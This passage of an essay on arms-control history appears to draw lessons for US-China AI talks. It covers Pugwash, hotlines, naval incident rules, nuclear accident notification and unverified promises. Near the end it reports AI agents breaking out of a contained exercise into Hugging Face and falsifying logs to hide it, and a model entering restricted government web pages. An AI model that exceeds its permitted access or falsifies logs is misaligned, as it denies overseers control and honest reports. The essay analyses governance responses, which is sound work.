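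The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained the argument against missile defences to Kosygin over lunch, but it went badly. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". According to the American notes, summarised in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, Kosygin said that offensive weapons were the real cause of tension, and that he would only discuss offence and defence together. McNamara answered that he wanted limits on both. Later that day Kosygin was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had said that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones. McNamara saw the difference in cost as a reason why no shield could win an arms race, but Kosygin thought it a "commercial approach" to the problem. Johnson asked repeatedly when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives, but Kosygin wanted to deal with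 Vietnam and the Middle East first.

Contacts between scientists continued. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on ABMs and a Soviet military official argued against them, and the disagreement caught the attention of political leaders in Moscow. Soviet officials attended a meeting of Doty's group that December. Formal arms talks opened in 1969. In December 1970 Soviet negotiators proposed a treaty on missile defences alone, which Kosygin had objected to at Glassboro. This time the Americans insisted on including offensive weapons. In May 1972 the two governments signed the ABM Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. The treaty allowed each side two defended sites, too few to protect a whole country.

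Evangelista makes the fullest case that scientists helped cause this change in *Unarmed forces* (1999). Using Russian archives and interviews, he concludes that groups working across borders were at times crucial to Soviet policy because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. In *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023), he quotes a report that Millionshchikov drafted for the Soviet Academy of Sciences in September 1972. Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the ABM Treaty, and said participants could unofficially inform the government bodies responsible. However, he was assessing his own movement, and his list covered most of the major arms control agreements of the previous decade.

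Rani found strong evidence that the meetings changed Soviet scientists' minds, but only weak evidence that the scientists then persuaded their government. Historians have found very little evidence that the scientists appealed directly to leaders, though Soviet secrecy could explain that. Soviet officials did come to use the American argument for limits, in private as well as in public. This looks like persuasion by the test that Ulbert and her colleagues propose, but the officials may only have used terms that would please the Americans.

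Several other explanations compete with the scientists' influence:

- *Technical failure.* If Soviet leaders already thought that an effective shield was impossible, a ban would give up almost nothing.
- *Cost.* Evangelista himself lists the burden of the arms race, along with memories of the Second World War, as a reason for Soviet restraint.
- *Parity.* In 1967 the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, so a freeze would have locked in its inferiority. By 1970 it had caught up.
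- *The American programme.* Washington had begun to deploy its own system, and Moscow had an obvious interest in stopping it.
- *The wish for an agreement.* The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and Kosygin wanted a success in arms control to improve relations.

Rani thinks it about equally likely that Soviet leaders would have accepted limits anyway and that the scientists' concerns were crucial. On those odds, there is about a 50 per cent chance that the most famous success of Track II dialogue changed government policy. One reader of her study pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with her calling it a "big win".

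Parity probably explains the timing of the agreement better than the scientists' influence does, because they had been making the same argument since 1964. It explains less well why the two governments chose to limit defensive weapons, which most people would assume are harmless. The idea of limiting them came from the American experts, and Soviet officials had to understand it before they could find it useful. The contacts may therefore have shaped the agreement without being the reason Moscow wanted one.

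### What leaders learn from meeting

Leaders can also change their minds without much contact. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and some Soviet forces went on alert. Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. On 18 November President Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were very afraid of attack and that someone ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended one. In January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech.

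The political scientist Beth Fischer argues that American policy reversed in these months and gives Able Archer much of the credit. But Reagan had already met the Soviet ambassador privately in February 1983, and a television film about nuclear war had depressed him that autumn. American and Soviet leaders had not held a summit since 1979, so Reagan did not learn through long contact that the Soviets might be afraid of him.

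Reagan first met Mikhail Gorbachev at Geneva in November 1985. They agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but disagreed about Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a planned missile shield. At Reykjavik in October 1986 they came close to agreeing to abolish their nuclear weapons, but failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI to the laboratory and Reagan refused. They had spent many hours together by then, but still could not resolve their disagreement over SDI.

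Scientists had been advising Moscow on that conflict. In April 1985, Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists told a Soviet audience that they had the problem the wrong way round, because Americans would stop supporting SDI if both sides began to cut their missiles. According to Physics Today, a group of Soviet scientists led by Evgenii Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev recommended cheap countermeasures instead of a Soviet copy of the shield. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped tying a deal on intermediate-range missiles to SDI, and a treaty followed that December. *Unarmed Forces* (Abrams, 2001), a review of Evangelista's book, also gives such contacts part of the credit for Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing in 1985 and his proposals at Reykjavik. Gorbachev had his own economic reasons to want cuts, so it is hard to say how much the advice mattered.

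The international relations scholars Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler think that the summits themselves changed what the leaders believed. Holmes argues that people can read intentions from faces, voices and gestures better than they can through letters or ambassadors. He bases this partly on mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when a person acts and when he watches someone else act, although neuroscientists dispute how much these cells explain. Wheeler argues that once two leaders have bonded, they trust each other enough to stop assuming the worst about each other's ambiguous actions, and can escape the security dilemma at least for a while. Neither scholar claims that every meeting has this effect.

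This fits the Amsterdam experiment in the last section, where two minutes of conversation helped players recognise a cooperative partner. But leaders can also misjudge each other. Neville Chamberlain came home from his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938 believing he could rely on Hitler's word. In February 1999 the prime ministers of India and Pakistan, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, held a warm summit in Lahore while Pakistani soldiers were moving into positions on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. The two countries were fighting by May. Sharif later said his generals had not told him about the operation, which they deny. If Sharif was telling the truth, Vajpayee could have judged him correctly and still not learned of the operation.

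Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how governments judge an adversary's intentions by comparing British assessments of Nazi Germany with assessments of the Soviet Union by the Carter and Reagan administrations. Leaders gave most weight to vivid personal impressions and to information that fitted what they already believed, while intelligence services looked mainly at military capabilities. Reagan's opinion of Gorbachev improved over their meetings. American intelligence analysts, who still focused on Soviet weapons, changed their view more slowly.

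Her findings support Holmes and Wheeler's claim that meetings influence leaders, but they are not evidence that the resulting impressions are accurate. They also suggest that a leader's trust may not spread to the officials who plan for war. For example, Bush had been Reagan's vice-president but did not share his confidence in Gorbachev, and his administration carried out a long review of policy toward the Soviet Union in 1989.

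### The scientists' dialogues on AI

Kubbig recommended in 1996 that Pugwash build the same kind of contacts with China. He thought the two governments would at most agree to "reserve differences and seek common ground", Zhou Enlai's formula from Bandung. The closest counterpart on AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings between Chinese and Western scientists and governance experts. Its signatories include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Xue Lan, who chairs a Chinese government expert committee on AI governance.

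| Meeting | Main request to governments and developers |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Keep AI systems from crossing five red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | Prepare jointly for AI emergencies, and fund research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Require developers to show that systems are safe before deployment, and agree on red lines that others can check |

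The Beijing statement was the most specific. It said that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could cross the other lines.

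The scientists agreed on these lines after a two-day meeting, but some of the wording masks further disagreements. A government would have to decide what counts as an "undue" increase in power, and the first line permits a system to help improve itself as long as people approve.

The International AI Safety Report summarises the evidence about what AI can do and what might go wrong, and makes no policy recommendations. Governments commissioned it at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and Bengio chairs it. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, including the United States and China, and by international bodies. In Haas's terms, the report offers shared causal beliefs without a shared policy, and even the causal beliefs are incomplete. The 2025 edition reported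 that some experts find loss of control over AI implausible, others think it likely, and others consider it unlikely but serious enough to need attention. Officials in Washington and Beijing can at least start from the same account of that disagreement. But TIME reported that the United States had declined to back the second edition, which appeared in February 2026.

As of October 2026, no government appears to have adopted the five red lines as policy. The closest step came at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting, when 27 countries and the European Union promised to work out thresholds for severe AI risks. Examples of these risks included AI help with chemical or biological weapons and AI systems that replicate without human approval. The United States signed, but China, which attended the summit, did not.

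The European Union went further in its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the safety chapter must assess the risks of weapons development, cyberattacks and loss of control, and Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted it. This fits the route Haas describes, in which an expert takes a role inside an institution and brings his ideas with him. But it happened among governments that are not rivals in AI, and many other people were proposing similar rules. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold official talks, which could give the scientists an opening, as the arms talks of 1969 did for Pugwash, but neither government accepted any of the red lines by agreeing to talk.

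Evangelista doubts that the Soviet precedent will transfer easily to China. Pugwash was valuable partly because Soviet and American scientists had so few other contacts, whereas Chinese and American scientists meet often. He also asks whether Chinese scientists have the access to their leaders that Soviet academicians had, and whether those leaders could overrule their security establishment.

The participants' agreement is also weak evidence of what experts in general believe, because the organisers choose whom to invite. Suppose that China and the United States have 1,000 AI experts each, and that 300 in each country think that losing control of AI is a serious danger. A meeting of ten from each 300 will reach a consensus whatever the other 1,400 think. The real proportion in each country is unknown, but a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers suggests that experts disagree. Depending on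 how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as extinction. Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell, another regular participant, are among the best-known of those who are worried. Prominent sceptics such as Yann LeCun have not signed the statements, so a president who receives one can easily find a distinguished scientist who disagrees with it.

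Governments can also choose who takes part. According to an H-Diplo review of research on Pugwash, Communist Party control prevented scientists in Czechoslovakia from participating independently. The Soviet government decided who could attend and tried to dictate what they said, and one Soviet participant was a KGB agent. A statement signed by such a delegation is poor evidence of what its country's scientists think, but it may be better evidence of what its government is prepared to consider, which is more useful for a rival to know.

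## Hotlines, notifications and rules for incidents

Emergency procedures require only that two governments both want to avoid a war neither planned, even if they disagree about almost everything else. Officials agree in advance who will contact whom, about what and how fast, while each side keeps its weapons and aims.

### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a letter from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about 12 hours to reach President Kennedy in full. The Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his telegrams through Western Union, which collected them by bicycle. When Khrushchev decided to withdraw the missiles, he had his reply read on Radio Moscow to save time.

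In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line, which opened on 30 August. It was a teleprinter link, not a telephone, with a cable running through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki and a radio backup through Tangier. The Americans wrote in English and the Soviets in Russian, and the receiving side translated, so each leader chose his own words. Writing also gave both sides time to think. Operators tested the line every hour, sometimes with passages from Shakespeare or Chekhov.

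The 1963 agreement left each leader to decide what counted as an emergency and when to send a message. The other government promised only to deliver the message promptly to its own leader. Under a 1971 agreement, each side also had to notify the other at once if an accident might detonate a nuclear weapon, or if its warning systems detected unidentified objects and this could create a risk of nuclear war.

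Leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Six-Day War of June 1967. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, USS Liberty, and American carriers sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Kosygin, that the planes were going to investigate, so that Soviet ships in the area would not mistake their purpose. Two days later Kosygin used the line to warn that Moscow might take military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The hotline carried both the reassurance and the threat faster than an ambassador could have.

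### Rules for warships that follow each other

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships constantly shadowed each other, and their captains maneuvered dangerously. In May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American carrier.

The American and Soviet navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972, in the same week as the ABM Treaty. A ship that follows another must stay far enough away not to endanger it or get in its way. The Soviets wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships, but the Americans refused, and the agreement leaves distance to the captain's judgement. Crews may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships in mock attacks, or shine searchlights at a ship's bridge. Pilots may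 not rehearse attacks on ships or perform stunts over them. As a rule, each side warns shipping three to five days before any activity that could endanger ships or aircraft.

A captain who thinks the other side is breaking a rule can say so immediately with agreed signals. His navy then raises the matter with the other country's naval attaché. Once a year, delegations of naval officers meet to review the incidents, often with photographs and film. The meetings are private and the officers have commanded ships, which makes it easier to concede that a captain behaved badly. The reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when most other contacts stopped.

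The US Navy counted more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year by the early 1980s, a fall of roughly 60 per cent. These figures come from one side, which decided for itself what was serious. The agreement was also far from the only thing that changed:

- Relations between the two governments improved in 1972.
- The Vietnam War ended, and with it years of carrier operations that Soviet ships had followed closely.
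- The Soviet navy had only recently begun to operate far from home in the 1960s, and its crews became more experienced.

Better relations can't explain the whole fall in incidents, because the count was still low in the early 1980s, when relations were terrible and the Soviet fleet was larger than before. The agreement was also severely tested in October 1973, when about 150 American and Soviet ships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war, but no collision between them was reported. Experience is harder to rule out as an explanation, though the annual reviews were a way for both navies to learn from it. I think the agreement probably deserves a good part of the credit, but nobody can say how much.

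The safety rules did not settle where ships had the right to sail. In February 1988, two American warships sailed through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed, to assert a right of passage that it denied. Crews on both sides knew the rules, but Soviet ships deliberately bumped the American ones to express their government's objection.

### Routine notices, and accidents at nuclear plants

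Leaders seldom use hotlines, and most of the messages that prevent false alarms are routine. In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, an idea that US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had promoted. Warner had signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement as navy secretary. The American centre is in the State Department and the Soviet one was in the Ministry of Defence. Both had staff on duty day and night.

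For example, under a 1988 agreement, a country that plans to launch a long-range ballistic missile notifies the other country's centre at least 24 hours ahead, giving the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile should land. The receiving centre passes the notice to the officers who run its country's warning systems, so that they can recognise the missile when it appears.

Advance notice of a launch is useless if it does not reach the radar crews who will detect it. Norway told its neighbours through diplomatic channels, weeks in advance, that it would launch a scientific rocket in January 1995, but Russian radar crews never received the message. They thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine, and President Yeltsin's aides activated his nuclear briefcase before the rocket's course showed that it was harmless.

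In 2013 Washington and Moscow also agreed to use the centres to ask about malicious computer activity that seemed to come from the other's territory. The Obama administration used them in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election, but Moscow kept denying that it had interfered. Such a channel is much less useful for dealing with deliberate acts than for clearing up accidents.

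After Chernobyl, governments wrote the rules for reporting nuclear accidents. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and two days later workers at a Swedish power station more than 1,000 kilometres away set off radiation alarms. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening, after Swedish diplomats began asking questions. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident was in force by the end of October.

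The convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and affect safety in another country. The state where the accident happens must immediately tell the countries that might be affected what happened, when and where, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must then send them the information they need to protect themselves, such as the likely cause, the weather and radiation measurements.

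The state that had the accident also decides whether it was serious enough to report, and the convention has no penalty for failing to report. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied that there had been an accident and no government sent a notice. The levels in Europe were harmless, so even if Russia had admitted the release, it could have argued that the convention did not apply. Radiation sets off detectors wherever it lands, so a government that hides a nuclear accident has to expect that others will discover it.

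### Calls that nobody answered

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane about 110 kilometres from the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan without permission. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers. He and his staff telephoned for hours, but nobody would take their calls. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

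The two countries already had procedures for communicating. In 1998 they had agreed to set up a line between their leaders and had begun annual talks on safety at sea. One explanation for the unanswered calls is that Chinese officers are not allowed to speak to foreigners in a crisis until the leadership has decided the official position. Anyone who picks up the telephone has to say something, so it is safest for an official without instructions not to answer. Written messages like those the 1963 hotline carried would suit such a system better.

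That explanation does not fit what happened in February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, soon asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. The Chinese defence ministry received and understood the request but refused it, saying publicly that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Governments also refuse larger sets of talks to apply pressure.

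### The seat-belt objection

Chinese officials are wary of these procedures because they think crisis rules could encourage risky behaviour, and they have told American counterparts that such rules are like a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. American ships and aircraft patrol close to China's coast. If both sides know how to avoid a collision, the patrols become safer for the Americans, which gives them less reason to stop. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, said that the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign military ships and planes to stay away.

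The Americans answer that international law allows the patrols and that they will continue them with or without safety rules. They also blame the danger on the way Chinese pilots and captains respond. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky or coercive intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade.

One version of the Chinese objection is that rules would cause more collisions by encouraging the United States to fly more patrols. Suppose it flies 100 patrols a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision, which means one collision every ten years on average. If rules halved the risk per patrol, there would be one every 20 years. The rules would cause more collisions only if they led the United States to fly more than 200 patrols a year. That seems unlikely, since such a small risk of collision hardly limits the number of flights.

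The other version of the objection is harder to answer. If China minds US patrols more than the risk of collisions, that risk is useful to it, because it might persuade the United States to stay further away. China would then not fully share the wish to avoid accidents, on which all these procedures depend. The Soviet record gives the objection some support. In the early 1980s the US Navy held large exercises close to Soviet waters while the Incidents at Sea Agreement was in force. There is no good evidence that the agreement encouraged the exercises, but it clearly did not discourage them.

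China has accepted some rules anyway. The Chinese and US militaries signed non-binding rules for encounters at sea in 2014 and added rules for encounters in the air in 2015. They review how the rules are working every year, most recently in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). Earlier that month, defence officials held two days of talks in Washington on crisis communications. They are also working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, but The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that progress is slow because American officials disagree among themselves.

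### From Geneva to the Super Intelligence Dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting dedicated to the risks of AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2023. The American delegation raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on Chinese technology. They issued no joint statement and didn't meet again for a second session while Biden was president, although the two leaders made their statement on nuclear weapons in November 2024.

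The US and Chinese governments discussed AI again in September 2026, during trade negotiations in the United States. The Chinese commerce ministry called this their first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, chaired the talks.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington. When it ended, the governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese version. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the governments promised faster work on military crisis communications. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the leaders had agreed on that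 term, but the Chinese foreign ministry calls them the China-US AI Dialogue.

Bessent explained the American view of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in command of them, and to have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

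A Chinese agenda for November was more specific about the channel. 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reprinted it from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. It proposed that the governments:

- define a major risk and a serious loss of control;
- decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information;
- agree on what happens when one side fails to report.

A person close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that there had been too little time in September to deal with such details.

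They do not seem to have dealt with them at the leaders' next meeting either. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November, and Trump said afterwards that both thought some minimal safeguards would be good. When a reporter asked what that meant, he replied they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Bessent said that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this.

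The dialogue had a separate date. On 24 November, the Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month, and the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from 聯合新聞網, said the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. As of 3 December, neither government appears to have announced that the meeting took place or settled anything.

### An AI incident, step by step

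The channel is a response to earlier incidents. In June 2026, during internal training and testing, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. In July, nearly 700 agents (AI systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves) built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what should have been a contained exercise. They also falsified logs to hide what they were doing, VOA reported.

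The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on how AI agents could cause an international crisis. If agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, he wrote, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The new channel is meant to help with this, but its rules are less detailed than those for nuclear accidents.

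| | Convention on nuclear accidents | US-China channel for AI incidents, on public information in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a message | A release of radioactive material that could matter for safety in another country | A "serious" incident, with no definition |
| Who sends and receives it | Contact points that each state names in advance, and the International Atomic Energy Agency | Not announced |
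| How soon | Immediately | Promptly, with no deadline |
| What it contains | What happened, when and where, then the likely cause, weather and measurements | Not announced |

Suppose an American company's AI agents break into a Chinese hospital group's computers, and events follow the timetable of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and press accounts date that attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

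In the hypothetical case, the agents are inside the hospital group's systems from day 1 to day 3. The hospitals know of the attack by day 6, and on day 10 the American company works out that it was the source. For those four days, Beijing can see an intrusion from American servers, while Washington has nothing to report. If a Chinese official uses the channel to ask about it, an honest American official can only say that he doesn't know.

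**Domestic reporting.** On day 10 the company knows, but the US government still may not. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents. A California law in force since January 2026 gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the reports go to a state office, and a break-in that injures nobody might not qualify. Chinese rules give operators of critical infrastructure an hour to report a serious network incident. The victim's government could therefore hear of an apparent attack weeks before the other government learned of an accident, and might already have begun to retaliate. Information also failed to pass within a country in 1995, when a warning reached Russia but not the radar crews who needed it.

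**Threshold.** American officials now have to decide whether to send an alert. Triolo thinks unauthorised access by an agent is a likely trigger, and if he is right, they should send one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the agents only read files, this incident would fall below Chan's threshold, as would the one in Australia. A low threshold would produce many alerts, each revealing a weakness in an American company's controls. Under a high threshold, officials would send no alert until people had been hurt, when Beijing would be least inclined to believe an explanation.

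**Staffing.** Each side needs people to write and read the messages. Triolo suggests using technical staff at existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Economic officials have led the talks so far, but it would be odd to leave the channel with them, because the Chinese officials who must decide whether the hospitals are under attack work in cyber defence and the military. The naval reviews worked partly because the officers who met understood ships. The unanswered calls of 2001 suggest that the person on duty needs standing permission to reply.

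**Secrets.** A useful alert would tell the hospitals which servers the agents used, how they got in and whether any are still active. The agents might have got in through a software flaw that nobody else knows about and that American systems may share. Information about why the company's safeguards failed could help a competitor or a thief. Triolo thinks that whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect such information. Chan suggests in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that they begin with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details. But an alert without those details would be hard to believe, because American and Chinese spies break into each other's systems all the time, and an intelligence service caught in a hospital network would also say that it was an accident.

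An early, detailed message could be more believable. If Washington reports the intrusion before the Chinese have noticed it, and explains how to close the gap, it gives up access that a spy would want to keep. Once the hospitals have found the intruders, as they have by day 6 in this example, that access is already lost, and a spy could share the same details while losing almost nothing more. The channel's value therefore depends heavily on how quickly companies detect what their own agents are doing, and OpenAI took a week after the end of the Hugging Face attack to find out.

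**Response.** Even if Beijing believes the explanation, neither government has said what should happen next. The company can shut down agents that run on its own servers, but to be sure that none are left in the hospitals' systems, its engineers would probably want to see Chinese logs. Chinese officials would have to decide whether to show them to an American company. The hotline's operators tested the line by sending passages of Shakespeare, and the governments could likewise rehearse their response with invented incidents to learn who picks up the message before a real one occurs.

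## Promises without inspection

Officials use hotlines and alerts once something has gone wrong. A government that makes a promise rules out an action beforehand, but if nobody inspects, its rival has to guess whether it has kept its word. Many of these promises are political commitments, but a treaty without inspection works in much the same way.

Governments sometimes keep promises that no one can inspect. A government may expect that if it breaks the promise, its rival will retaliate, usually by breaking it too. It may want other governments to believe its next promise. It may fear trouble at home, where legislators can refuse funding, officials can talk to the press and voters can punish a leader for breaking his word. It may also never have wanted the weapon much.

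Retaliation, a damaged reputation and trouble at home deter cheating only if somebody finds out. They restrain governments more in countries with a free press, where a secret weapons programme is much harder to run. A government that doesn't want the weapon will do without it even if it could cheat undetected. Its promise can still help, though Gray would call it unimportant, because a rival that didn't believe it might build the weapon out of fear.

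### How much the future has to count

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a state gets 5 by racing alone, 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. Suppose the two states play it every year, with no known end. Let *w* be the weight a government gives next year's payoff relative to this year's. If *w* is 0.9, a payoff of 4 next year is worth 3.6 today. An impatient leader, or one who expects to lose office soon, has a low *w*.

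Suppose also that each side sees any breach and responds by racing forever. A state that keeps its promise gets 4 every year, which is worth 4/(1 − *w*) in total. A state that breaks it gets 5 this year and 2 in every later year, worth 5 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*). Keeping the promise is at least as good when 4 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + 2*w*, that is, when *w* ≥ 1/3. Most governments could meet that condition. Even if both sides returned to restraint after one year of racing, a *w* of 1/2 would be enough, because the state that cheated would gain 1 this year and lose 2 the next.

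Without inspection, though, a breach may stay hidden. If the rival has a chance *d* of discovering it each year, the cheating state gets 5 every year until then, and the threshold for *w* rises to 1/(1 + 2*d*). With a 10 per cent chance of discovery each year, *w* must be at least 5/6.

With a decisive technology, the rival may see a breach immediately and still be too late to respond. Suppose this happens with probability *q*, and the cheat then gets 5 in every later year. Otherwise both sides race and the cheat gets 2 in each of those years. The cheat's average payoff in later years is 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 3*q*, so keeping the promise is at least as good as cheating when *w* ≥ 1/(3(1 − *q*)).

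| Chance *q* that a breach brings a lasting win | Lowest *w* at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 |
| 2/3 or more | None |

At *q* = 2/3, a state that cheats can expect 4 in each year after the breach, the same as restraint would bring, and it gains an extra 1 in the first year. A government therefore does better by cheating, however patient it is. Inspection would help only if it gave the rival enough warning to catch up, which would lower *q*. The real situation is probably worse than the table shows, because a state that suspects its rival of planning a breakout has a reason to go first, and the calculation leaves out this fear.

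Promises alone are therefore least reliable for technologies that governments consider decisive, and some leaders talk about AI in those terms. *Bessent* (Frudd 2026) quotes President Trump telling reporters on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI is his administration's name for AI). A president who believed this literally would put *q* close to 1, though Trump was not estimating a probability.

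He could also be wrong. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, but this monopoly did not bring it a lasting victory. The calculation depends on what leaders believe about *q*, and long contact between experts might change that belief. So might evidence that the winner would be in danger too. Suppose *q* is 0.7, but half of all wins end with the winner losing control of its own AI and getting 0 from then on. The cheat's average payoff in later years falls from 4.1 to 2.35, and restraint holds if *w* is at least 0.38. If both governments took loss of control seriously, they could keep a promise that would otherwise be hopeless.

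### The testing moratorium, 1958–61

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons in early November 1958, just after test-ban talks opened in Geneva. They had no treaty and no inspectors, but aircraft could collect radioactive debris and seismographs could pick up large explosions, so nobody could have hidden a major atmospheric test. Small underground tests were harder to detect.

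The promise weakened over time. In December 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States would consider itself free to resume testing but would give notice first. Khrushchev said the Soviet Union would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that nuclear tests would resume. The physicist Andrei Sakharov passed him a note arguing against it, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues. The Soviet Union announced the decision at the end of August and began testing on 1 September. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest man-made explosion ever, at roughly 50 megatons. The United States tested underground within two weeks, but it wasn't ready to begin a series of atmospheric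 tests until April 1962.

The moratorium lasted almost three years, as the calculation would predict when breaches are visible and bring no lasting win. It ended because Khrushchev came to want tests more than he wanted the other side's restraint, and he did not try to hide it. His secret preparations gave him a head start of more than seven months in atmospheric testing, but this was not decisive. In 1963 the same three governments signed a treaty that banned such tests. The American military chiefs had learned from the experience and supported the treaty only on the condition that the United States stayed ready to test again.

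The Americans had also stretched the terms of the moratorium. Scientists at Los Alamos ran small experiments in which the nuclear reaction released less energy than a pound of high explosive. Eisenhower's government decided that these were not weapons tests and did not announce them. It may have been right, but nobody had agreed on a definition of a test.

### Germ weapons made in secret

The Biological Weapons Convention is the worst failure of an unchecked promise. Governments signed it in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It forbids states to develop, make or stockpile germs and toxins, except in types and quantities that they can justify for peaceful purposes such as vaccines. It does not provide for inspectors. A state that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation.

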